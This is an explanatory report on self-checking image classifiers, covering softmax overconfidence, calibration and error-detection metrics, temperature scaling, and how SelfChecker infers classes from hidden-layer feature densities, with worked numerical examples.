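# Self-checking deep neural networks: detecting a classifier's unreliable predictions and offering alternatives

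## What it means for a classifier to check its own predictions

A self-checking classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes and estimates whether each of its answers is likely to be wrong. The classifiers in this report are deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic units. The settings of those units come from training on labelled examples rather than from hand-written rules. Such networks read handwriting, recognise traffic signs and help doctors with diagnosis. Weiss and Tonella (2021) point out in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* that a network computes a prediction for any input, however uncertain that prediction is. One of their examples is a self-driving car that crashed into an overturned truck, probably because its training data included too few overturned trucks.

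The check runs on one input at a time while the classifier is in use. Ordinary testing measures how often a classifier errs on a labelled collection, but it doesn't identify which future predictions will be wrong. Software engineers usually call the checking component a supervisor or a runtime monitor, while machine-learning researchers describe much the same job as failure detection, misclassification detection or selective classification. Some checkers use information from inside the network. SelfChecker, for instance, compares the final prediction with what the hidden layers suggest. Others use only the confidence that the classifier already outputs.

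### From an image to a prediction

For example, a classifier for handwritten digits can be trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It receives each image as a grid of pixel values. The first layer turns the grid into a list of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous layer's list into a new one. The list a layer produces is called its *layer features* for that input. In the later layers of a well-trained network, images of the same class tend to have similar features, and several checking methods rely on this.

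The final layer turns the last set of features into ten *logits*, one raw score per digit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. With $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$, the probability of that class is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a handwritten 7 a logit of 5 for "7", 3 for "1" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The exponentials of these logits are about 148.4, 20.1 and eight 1s, which add up to about 176.5. Dividing each exponential by that total gives 84% for "7", 11% for "1" and a little over half a percent for each of the rest. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, here "7", and that probability, 84%, is the *softmax confidence*.

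The ten digit probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no eleventh output for "not a digit". The softmax confidence is the largest of the ten probabilities, so it can never drop below 10%.

### Familiar, deviating and out-of-distribution inputs

*Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) sorts the inputs that a deployed classifier receives into three kinds. A *familiar* input, such as a clear handwritten digit, comes from the same distribution as the training data. A *deviating* input, such as the same digit blurred, keeps its meaning for a person but looks unlike the training data. An *out-of-distribution* input, such as a photograph of a shoe given to the digit classifier, belongs to none of the classes in the training data. Deviating inputs can cause misclassifications. In one of the paper's examples, a network mistakes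 a brightened 7 for a 1, and in another, it mistakes a blurry picture of a dress for a pullover.

Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Many papers use "out-of-distribution" for anything that differs from the training data, including blurred digits. Others use "covariate shift" for changes that preserve the label and "semantic shift" or "new-class shift" for unknown classes. The narrow sense of "out-of-distribution", which covers only inputs from unknown classes, is more useful here because the classifier cannot be right on those inputs.

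The boundary between familiar and deviating inputs is partly a matter of judgment. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4, with nothing in the decline to mark where the images stopped being familiar.

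*Adversarial examples* are a case apart: someone has altered the input slightly and on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies it.

### Accept the answer or raise an alarm

Nearly every checker follows one rule, which Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) state in general form in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Alongside the classifier, a function $g$ gives each input $x$ a score. The system accepts the prediction if $g(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and otherwise raises an *alarm*. The score can be the softmax confidence, the closeness of the layer features to those of training examples, or the degree to which different layers agree. The rule doesn't specify what should follow an alarm. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, mention stopping a car at the roadside and passing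 a medical image to a doctor as possible responses.

Raising the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct answers. The threshold is usually chosen using labelled examples held out from training, so that it meets a practical requirement such as refusing at most 20% of cases or leaving at most 5% errors among the accepted ones. Such a threshold works well on new inputs similar to those examples. But when Jaeger and colleagues applied one such procedure to increasingly corrupted images, its guarantee on the error rate began to fail.

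### Three goals that are easy to confuse

A self-checking classifier needs to predict whether a given answer is wrong. Papers often confuse this goal with detecting unusual inputs or giving each answer an accurate probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) already treats error prediction and the detection of unusual inputs as two problems, though it tries the same score, softmax confidence, on both. Because the confusion has persisted, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors for unusual data, monitors for model errors, and monitors for operating conditions such as weather or time of day. Its test case is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

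Unusual inputs and wrong answers overlap only partly. Jaeger and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on 94.3% of ordinary test images and 72.8% of corrupted ones, averaged over 15 types of corruption at five intensities. If a detector flagged all the corrupted images and no others, the classifier would still be right on nearly three quarters of the flagged images. Classifiers also make errors on familiar inputs. Weiss and Tonella show a handwritten figure that could be a 1 or a 4, and no amount of training would make it possible to tell which one the writer meant.

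Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, one that rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts every image from inside it, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would stop. In 18 experiments with images from unknown classes, the setting that suits such a detector best, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. The errors it missed were all on images from inside the training distribution. With blurred, brightened or pixelated images and with adversarial examples, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

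A score built to express doubt about the label is also a poor guide to whether the input belongs to the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. The paper also examines photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, that contain objects from several classes. Networks are rightly unsure how to label these photographs, even though they are as much a part of the training distribution as the rest of the collection. The paper counts high uncertainty on such images as a failure, which it is if the aim is to detect unusual inputs, but that uncertainty seems reasonable if the aim is to detect errors. The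 confident answer about the airplane is a failure under either aim, since it is bound to be wrong.

The remaining goal is *calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To compute expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

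A checker that works by threshold needs wrong answers to score lower than right ones, but the scores can be on any scale and need not be calibrated. Jaeger and colleagues stress that calibration and this ranking of answers are independent properties. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. Another classifier might report 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one. A threshold between the two values would catch all of its mistakes, even though it is very overconfident about them.

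Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many popular techniques for calibration and for detecting unknown classes made it harder to tell a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. An earlier conference version of that work, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), attributes part of this harm to training methods that improve calibration by lowering confidence on all inputs, which makes easy and hard inputs more difficult to distinguish. The same paper reports that a suitable method can improve both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

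### Measuring a checker

Two rates describe a checker at a fixed threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of wrong predictions that trigger an alarm, and the *false positive rate* is the share of correct predictions that do. A third quantity, *precision*, is the share of alarms that are right. The *F1 score* combines precision with the true positive rate through their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{true positive rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{true positive rate}}$$

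The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a checker cannot get a good F1 score by raising an alarm on everything.

All of these depend on the threshold, but *AUROC* does not. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For a checker, that is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier shows how AUROC differs from calibration. Its wrong answers had an average softmax confidence of 86%, which is misleading as a probability of being right, but ranking answers by the same confidence gave an AUROC of 97%.

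*AURC* is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. For example, if five predictions, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, then accepting the first one, two, three, four and five gives error rates of 0, 0, 33%, 25% and 40%, which average to about 20%. If both errors had come last, the average would have been 13%. Even with perfect ranking, AURC stays above zero if the classifier makes any mistakes.

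Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC for that reason. Some checking methods change how the classifier trains, and therefore which errors it makes. A method that made the classifier worse by adding easily spotted errors could raise its AUROC, but AURC would penalize the additional errors. However, AURC combines the classifier's accuracy with how well the method detects errors, so a low value may only reflect an accurate classifier.

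### How many alarms are right

If a classifier gets 5% of 10,000 inputs wrong, it makes 500 wrong predictions and 9,500 correct ones. A checker that catches 60% of errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of correct answers would catch 300 of the wrong predictions, miss 200, and raise 190 false alarms. The operator would see 490 alarms, of which 300, or 61%, are right. The error rate among the 9,510 accepted answers would be 2.1%, down from 5%.

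Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a checker detects wrong predictions. This checker's verdict is correct on 9,610 of the 10,000 inputs, or 96.1%, but a checker that never raised an alarm would score 95%.

The 61% is not a property of the checker alone. With $e$ for the classifier's error rate, precision is

$$\frac{\text{TPR} \cdot e}{\text{TPR} \cdot e + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-e)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If those stay at 60% and 2% while the error rate changes, 10,000 inputs give these results:

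| Error rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed errors | Share of alarms that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 40 | 23% | 34% |
| 5% | 300 | 190 | 200 | 61% | 61% |
| 20% | 1,200 | 160 | 800 | 88% | 71% |

As the classifier's error rate falls, a larger share of the alarms are false, and below about 3.2% false alarms outnumber correct ones. F1 also depends on the error rate, so F1 scores from test sets with different error rates are not directly comparable. A checker may look better on blurred images only because the classifier makes more mistakes there. In practice, the checker's true and false positive rates also rarely stay fixed, because a change in the inputs alters the scores used to raise alarms as well as the classifier's errors.

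Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, with its AUROC of 97%, misclassified only 1.69% of its test images. Precision, the share of alarms that were real errors, averaged roughly 48% across the possible levels of errors caught. That is far better than the 1.7% that random alarms would achieve, but well below the AUROC of 97%. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) reports similar precision for a traffic-sign classifier's monitor at a single setting. The monitor raised an alarm on 4.58% of familiar signs, and 54.54% of those alarms flagged real misclassifications.

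## Why a wrong prediction can come with high confidence

When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier trained on handwritten digits, it labelled the noise as digits with an average softmax confidence of 91%. For characters from printed typefaces, the average was 92%. The network was more confident about these images than about its mistakes on real digits. This high confidence comes partly from the softmax formula and partly from how the networks are trained and designed.

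### Softmax only compares classes with each other

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 100 from all ten logits of the handwritten 7 in the earlier example leaves its confidence at 84%, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the division. If uniformly low logits indicated that an image resembled no digit, softmax would discard that information.

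The differences also pass through an exponential, so a modest lead is enough for high confidence. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. The digit classifier would assign low confidence to a photograph of a shoe only if several digits had nearly equal logits. Ordinary training does nothing to make this happen, since the training data contain no shoes.

### Training keeps enlarging the logits

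Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that equals $-\ln p$ for each training example, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the true class. The loss falls as $p$ rises and would reach zero only at $p = 1$, which requires an infinite gap between the true class's logit and the others. The network can therefore keep lowering the loss on a correctly classified example by scaling up the logits. Doubling the logits of the handwritten 7 raises the confidence from 84% to 98% and cuts the loss from 0.173 to 0.019 without changing the answer. But if a new image with the same logits is really a 1 with a heavy top stroke, the doubling also raises the network's confidence in the wrong answer from 84% to 98%.

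*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on test images got worse. Further training was making the network more accurate but its probabilities less reliable. A network of this design had an expected calibration error of 12.7%, compared with 4.9% for a much older five-layer design on the same data.

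Guo and colleagues also found that calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider, and as they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They don't claim to have proved causation, but the pattern fits the explanation. A larger network can fit nearly all its training examples, and then the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to become more confident.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

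Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 for a negative one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves ever farther in almost any direction.

For any input, some units are active and the others output 0. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it never re-enters it.

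Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. Since there are finitely many regions and the line cannot return to any of them, it must eventually stay in one region for good. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

where $s_k$ is the rate at which that logit grows along the line and $a_k$ is a constant. If class $m$ has the highest rate, its probability is

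$$p_m = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} e^{\alpha (s_k - s_m) + a_k - a_m}}$$

Every difference $s_k - s_m$ is negative, so all the exponentials shrink towards 0 as $\alpha$ grows, and $p_m$ approaches 1. Only an exact tie for the highest rate could prevent this. Ties occur only in a negligible set of directions unless two logits have identical weights in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable after normal training.

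The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this. To measure how much scaling was needed in practice, they scaled up images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, over 98% still received a confidence above 95%.

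Real photographs gave less extreme results. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence averaged 95% on its own test images, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100. Its confidence was lower on the last two sets, but still much too high for images from classes it had not been trained on.

Hein and colleagues then trained networks to spread their probabilities evenly over the classes on noise images, including noise chosen to provoke high confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on ordinary noise to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Its confidence fell from 80% to 26% on pictures of house numbers but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100 photographs, so the training lowered confidence on some kinds of unfamiliar images but not others. The theorem still holds for the retrained networks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data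 in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the network itself by adding a class that is in effect a "none of these" output. Far from the training data, this class scores higher than the original classes, which rules out arbitrarily high confidence in them.

### Rounding to exactly 1

Computers store probabilities with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, and softmax returns exactly 1 once the top logit exceeds the second-highest by about 17, provided the others are much lower. Leads of 20 and 30 then produce the same confidence. Rounding barely raises the confidence, but it erases the order among the highest scores, so a checker can no longer use confidence to distinguish a very confident error from correct answers with the same score.

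Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding softmax confidences to exactly 1 noticeably weakened error detection in their more accurate networks, even at 32-bit precision. They recommend using 64-bit precision, where this rounding happens only once the largest logit leads the others by about 37, or dividing the logits by a constant before applying softmax.

### What SelfChecker's figures on wrong predictions show

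In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) argue for SelfChecker partly on the grounds that classifiers are often confident when they are wrong. They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Of its wrong predictions, 75% had a softmax confidence above 70%, and 63% were above 80%. They report similar results for other networks and datasets, and conclude that softmax confidence is unreliable.

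The simplest check, an alarm on every prediction with less than 80% confidence, is inadequate because it would miss 63% of the errors. The VGG-16 network in the paper's main experiments classified 92.17% of 10,000 test images correctly. If the same percentage applies to it, the alarm would miss about 490 of its 783 errors.

These figures don't rule out using confidence to rank predictions, because they leave out the 9,217 correct ones. If every correct prediction had a confidence above 99.5% and no wrong prediction did, a threshold of 99.5% would catch every error with no false alarms, and the AUROC would be 100%. If instead the correct predictions had the same spread of confidence as the wrong ones, confidence would do no better than guessing, and the AUROC would be 50%. Both cases are consistent with the published 75% and 63%.

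Hendrycks and Gimpel measured confidence on both right and wrong answers. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 80% on its wrong answers, about as high as VGG-16's, yet confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence on wrong answers was only 66%, but the AUROC was also lower, at 87%. Their digit classifier had the most confident errors of the three and the highest AUROC. The average confidence of errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a threshold can find them. The networks differ in accuracy and task, so the comparison doesn't show that more confident errors are easier to detect.

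*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence for the complaint. It plots the confidence of right and wrong predictions for a small CIFAR-10 network, and the two distributions overlap considerably. Corbière and colleagues attribute this to using the largest probability as the confidence score, since a wrong class can only become the prediction by receiving a higher probability than the true one. This overlap can occur even when the AUROC is high. At an AUROC of 93%, the wrong answer still gets the higher confidence in about 7% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and when errors are rare, that can be enough to produce many false alarms.

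### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a calibration method. It divides all logits by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. Developers choose the value that minimises cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps the largest one the largest. It cut the expected calibration error from 12.7% to 1.0% for the 110-layer design on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet.

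Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes for any one input, but it can change how different inputs rank by confidence, which is the order an alarm depends on. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless argue that it would be inappropriate to compare SelfChecker with a technique that uses temperature scaling, because scaling doesn't change how the confidence scores rank the classes and "therefore cannot separate errors from correct predictions". Corbière and colleagues had already claimed that scaling leaves this separation unaffected.

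With two classes it can't. The confidence is then $1/(1 + e^{-d/T})$, where $d$ is the lead of the top logit, so the input with the larger lead has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more classes, the confidence also depends on how many rivals there are and how far behind they lie. Here are two inputs whose order changes:

| Input | Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
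|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 8, −10) | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| B | (10, 7, 7) | 0.909 | 0.691 |

Input A has one rival class, with a logit 2 below that of the top class, while input B has two rivals, each with a logit 3 below. Relative to the top class, A's rival has a weight of $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, at temperature 1, and B's two rivals together have a weight of $2e^{-3}$, or 0.100. At temperature 2, the weights are $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, for A and $2e^{-1.5}$, or 0.446, for B. B's rivals have the larger total weight at temperatures above about 1.44.

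If the network is right about A and wrong about B, a threshold of 0.7 at temperature 2 accepts A and raises an alarm on B. No threshold could do this at temperature 1. If the network is wrong about A and right about B, the scaling makes detection worse, because the same threshold accepts the wrong prediction and raises an alarm on the correct one. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) makes the same distinction between the order of labels for one input and their order across inputs, also using a three-class example.

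In practice the reordering seems to matter little. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and measured how far each fell short of accepting all its correct answers before any wrong one. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left this shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced it the most. They also note that some other calibration methods apply an increasing function to the confidence itself. Those methods cannot reverse the order of two inputs, so the claim about ranking is correct for them.

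A temperature chosen for calibration is also not necessarily the best one for catching errors. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) choose the temperature that gives the best AURC on held-out examples, so that any change in the confidence ranking helps error detection. Comparing SelfChecker with temperature-scaled confidence would therefore have been legitimate, although the scaled version would probably have been only slightly stronger than plain softmax confidence.

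Temperature scaling does not prevent ReLU networks from being highly confident far from the training data. The gaps between logits grow without limit as an input moves away from the data, so dividing them by a fixed number only increases the distance at which confidence approaches 100%.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

An ambiguous input supports more than one label, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4. An unfamiliar input may have a clear label, but the training data give the network little basis for finding it. Collecting more examples can help with unfamiliar inputs but not with ambiguous ones. Researchers often call uncertainty from ambiguity *aleatoric* and uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic*.

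Softmax confidence is a better indicator of ambiguity than of unfamiliarity. If the training data contain many figures halfway between a 1 and a 4, half of them labelled each way, the network minimises cross-entropy by giving each label a probability of 50%. For an unfamiliar input, no nearby training examples constrain the output, which can be anything from an even split to near certainty. Low confidence can therefore come from either ambiguity or unfamiliarity, and high confidence does not rule out unfamiliarity.

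Ambiguity also limits what any checker can achieve. Rabanser and Papernot tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images that human labellers had disagreed about. The more the labellers disagreed, the less accurate the system's accepted predictions were. No ranking of predictions can remove these errors unless the system also refuses the ambiguous images.

Some methods try to distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar one. They run the same input through the network many times, switching off a random selection of units each time. Suppose there are two classes. If every run gives each class 50%, this suggests that the input is ambiguous. If half the runs give 99% to one class and the other half give 99% to the other, the average is still 50%, but the difference between runs suggests that the input is unfamiliar. These methods measure the average uncertainty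 within runs separately from the variation between them.

Jaeger and colleagues tried both measures with 50 runs per image. In theory, doubt within runs should work best on familiar images, and disagreement between runs should work best on images from unknown classes. Doubt within runs was generally better on familiar images, but disagreement showed no advantage on unfamiliar ones. When they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with added pictures of house numbers, disagreement did slightly worse, with an AURC of 45.3% compared with 42.9% for doubt within runs. The distinction is a sound description of why a prediction may fail, but these scores did not separate the two causes.

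### Newer vision models

Some newer image classifiers are underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks with three older ones on ImageNet and found that, on familiar images, the newer ones were right more often than their confidence implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an expected calibration error of 9.4%. An older network, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a calibration error of only 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer.

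On corrupted images, confidence rose relative to accuracy in both older and newer networks. The older networks became more overconfident. The newer ones had been underconfident to begin with, so the shift reduced their calibration error even though they made more mistakes. This improvement seems to come from two errors cancelling out rather than from better handling of unfamiliar images. A correction fitted to familiar images can therefore make calibration worse on unfamiliar ones. For a newer network called EVA, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 1.8 percentage points at the second-strongest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the strongest.

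The pattern also depends on the data. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and another newer network on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose along with classification error as they corrupted the images. They suspect the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar pictures, but they did not isolate the cause. Their results also concern calibration and don't establish whether the newer networks are better at giving lower confidence to their errors than to their correct answers.

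Overconfidence persists in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tests three model families, InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, on questions about medical images. Every model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy, and larger models were no less overconfident.

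*VL-Calibration* (2026) examines the sources of such errors through a manual review of 1,000 selected examples. Among wrong answers with confidence above 40%, the main source was misperception: the model confidently described visual details that were different in the image or missing from it. In other cases, prior expectations overrode what the image showed. A model can misread an image and then reason correctly from the misreading, so checking only the reasoning could miss the error.

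## How SelfChecker uses hidden layers to raise an alarm

An image classifier can have the right answer in a middle layer and a wrong one at the output. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) say that a network *overthinks* an input if an earlier layer already supports the right answer. Usually the later layers then only waste computation, but sometimes they replace the right answer with a wrong one. Xiao and colleagues designed SelfChecker to detect signs of this by looking for hidden layers whose features suggest a different class from the one the network predicts.

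### Right answers in the middle of a network

Hidden layers don't normally output classes, so Kaya and colleagues attached small classifiers at six points in each network, after roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. Each internal classifier pools the layer's features into a smaller set and turns them into class probabilities with a single layer of weights. In their main case study, Kaya and colleagues trained only the internal classifiers and froze the rest of the network, so its own predictions did not change.

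That network was VGG-16, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Its final output was right on 59% of the test images. On another 16%, the final output was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right. The final output or an internal classifier was therefore right on 75% of the images, and internal classifiers were right on about two fifths of the images that the final output got wrong. In other networks, this share was as high as half. Kaya and colleagues put the gap between the two kinds of accuracy at 4 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 13 for CIFAR-100 and 14 for Tiny ImageNet.

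The researchers suspect that later layers pick up confusing details. For 46 images, only the first internal classifier was right. One of these images shows a banana, which the final layer labelled as ice cream. Heatmaps suggest that the first classifier relied on the banana's overall shape and the final layer on its exposed top.

A more dramatic example is a network sabotaged during training to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final output.

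The 75% for VGG-16 overstates how well the network could recognize images, because it counts an image as a success if any of seven predictions is right, and seven different guesses will include the right answer more often than one. The correct internal predictions that were later replaced by wrong ones also had low confidence, averaging about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct internal predictions. When Kaya and colleagues tried stopping at the first internal prediction with high enough confidence, VGG-16's accuracy rose from 58.6% to at most 60.4%, so most of the lost answers were not recovered.

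A disagreement between layers also doesn't mean that the final layer is wrong. The first internal classifier was right on 24% of the images, including 3% that the final layer got wrong. But on about 38% of the images, the first classifier was wrong and the final layer was right. So a useful checker has to work out which layers' disagreements are informative.

Kaya and colleagues did find that disagreement is a warning sign. Their *confusion* score adds up the differences between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier:

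$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} \lVert p_{\text{final}} - p_i \rVert_1$$

The double bars mean that the absolute differences are summed over all classes. After rescaling, the score averaged −0.29 for VGG-16's correct predictions and 0.71 for its wrong ones. Compared with the average correct prediction, only 5.5% of the errors had less confusion, while 24% had more softmax confidence. This favours confusion, but the comparison leaves out how many correct predictions fall on the wrong side of each average, which could differ a lot between the two scores.

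### Preparing the layer features

Xiao and colleagues replaced the trained internal classifiers with a direct comparison between a new input's features and those of the training images. The network needs no retraining or modification. Before deployment, SelfChecker runs all the training images through the network and records the features at every layer, grouped by the images' true classes.

Convolutional layers scan an image with many small filters and produce a grid of values for each filter, so their raw output can be very long. SelfChecker shortens it by averaging over parts of the grids (mean-pooling). It then drops every unit whose output has a variance below $10^{-5}$ over the training images, because a unit that outputs nearly the same number for every image can't help distinguish classes.

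These steps save computation and can also prevent density estimation from failing. The density estimator in SciPy, a widely used scientific software library, doesn't support data that occupy fewer dimensions than the space they are in. This happens if a unit always outputs 0 or if there are too few examples. Xiao and colleagues had 400 training images per class for CIFAR-100, and 400 points can span at most 399 dimensions, so an estimator with this restriction would fail on any layer that kept 400 or more units.

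### Estimating how familiar the features are

*Kernel density estimation* measures how densely a set of examples covers each part of the feature space. It places a bell curve on every example and adds the curves up. For a single unit with activations $x_1, \dots, x_m$ on the training images of one class, the estimated density at a new activation $x$ is

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{mh} \sum_{i=1}^{m} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right), \qquad K(u) = \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

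where $K$ is the bell curve and $h$, the *bandwidth*, sets its width. A small bandwidth gives a jagged estimate with a peak at each example, and a large one gives a smooth, flat estimate.

The bandwidth can change which class has the highest density. Suppose a unit's activations were 0, 1 and 4 on three training images of the digit 1, and 3, 5 and 6 on three images of the digit 6. A new image gives an activation of 4. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the density is 0.266 for "1" and 0.072 for "6", because only examples very close to 4 contribute much and one of the 1s matches it exactly. With a bandwidth of 2, the density is 0.097 for "1" and 0.158 for "6", because more distant examples also contribute and the 6s are closer on average.

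Real layers have many units, so the bell curves become bumps in a space with many dimensions. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) gives the general formula, in which a matrix replaces $h$ and sets the width of the bumps in every direction. This forerunner of SelfChecker uses the same variance threshold and the same method for choosing the bandwidth, Scott's rule. The rule multiplies the spread of the data by a factor that Pincus (2011), in *KDE*, a message to SciPy's mailing list, writes as $n^{-1/(d+4)}$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions.

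With 5,000 training images per class, as in SelfChecker's version of MNIST, the factor given by Scott's rule is 0.18 for one unit and 0.88 for 64 units. In a layer with many units, each bump is therefore nearly as wide as the class itself. Xiao and colleagues use Scott's rule throughout and don't report how much a different bandwidth would change the alarms.

### From densities to an inferred class

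SelfChecker fits a separate density for each class at each layer. That makes 160 densities for VGG-16 on a ten-class dataset, and 2,000 for the 20-layer ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. When a new input arrives, SelfChecker evaluates all the densities at its features. The *inferred class* of a layer is the one with the highest density there:

$$\hat c_l(x) = \arg\max_c \hat f_{l,c}(v_l(x))$$

where $v_l(x)$ stands for the features that layer $l$ produces for input $x$, and $\hat f_{l,c}$ for the density of class $c$ at that layer.

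Comparing densities across classes makes sense only if every class keeps the same units in a layer, because densities over different numbers of units are on different scales. The published algorithm is unclear on this point, because it filters units separately for each class when fitting the densities but removes a single set of units when checking a new input.

Kim and colleagues used the densities differently, to select informative test inputs. They measured how *surprising* an input was, defined as $-\ln \hat f$ for the predicted class at one chosen layer. An input unlike anything in the training data has a low density and a high surprise. When it checks a classifier, SelfChecker ignores how low the densities are. It infers the class with the highest density at each layer, even if all the densities are low. Softmax has the same weakness. If a digit classifier labels a photograph of a shoe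 as an 8, and most of the layers SelfChecker consults also infer an 8, SelfChecker raises no provisional alarm.

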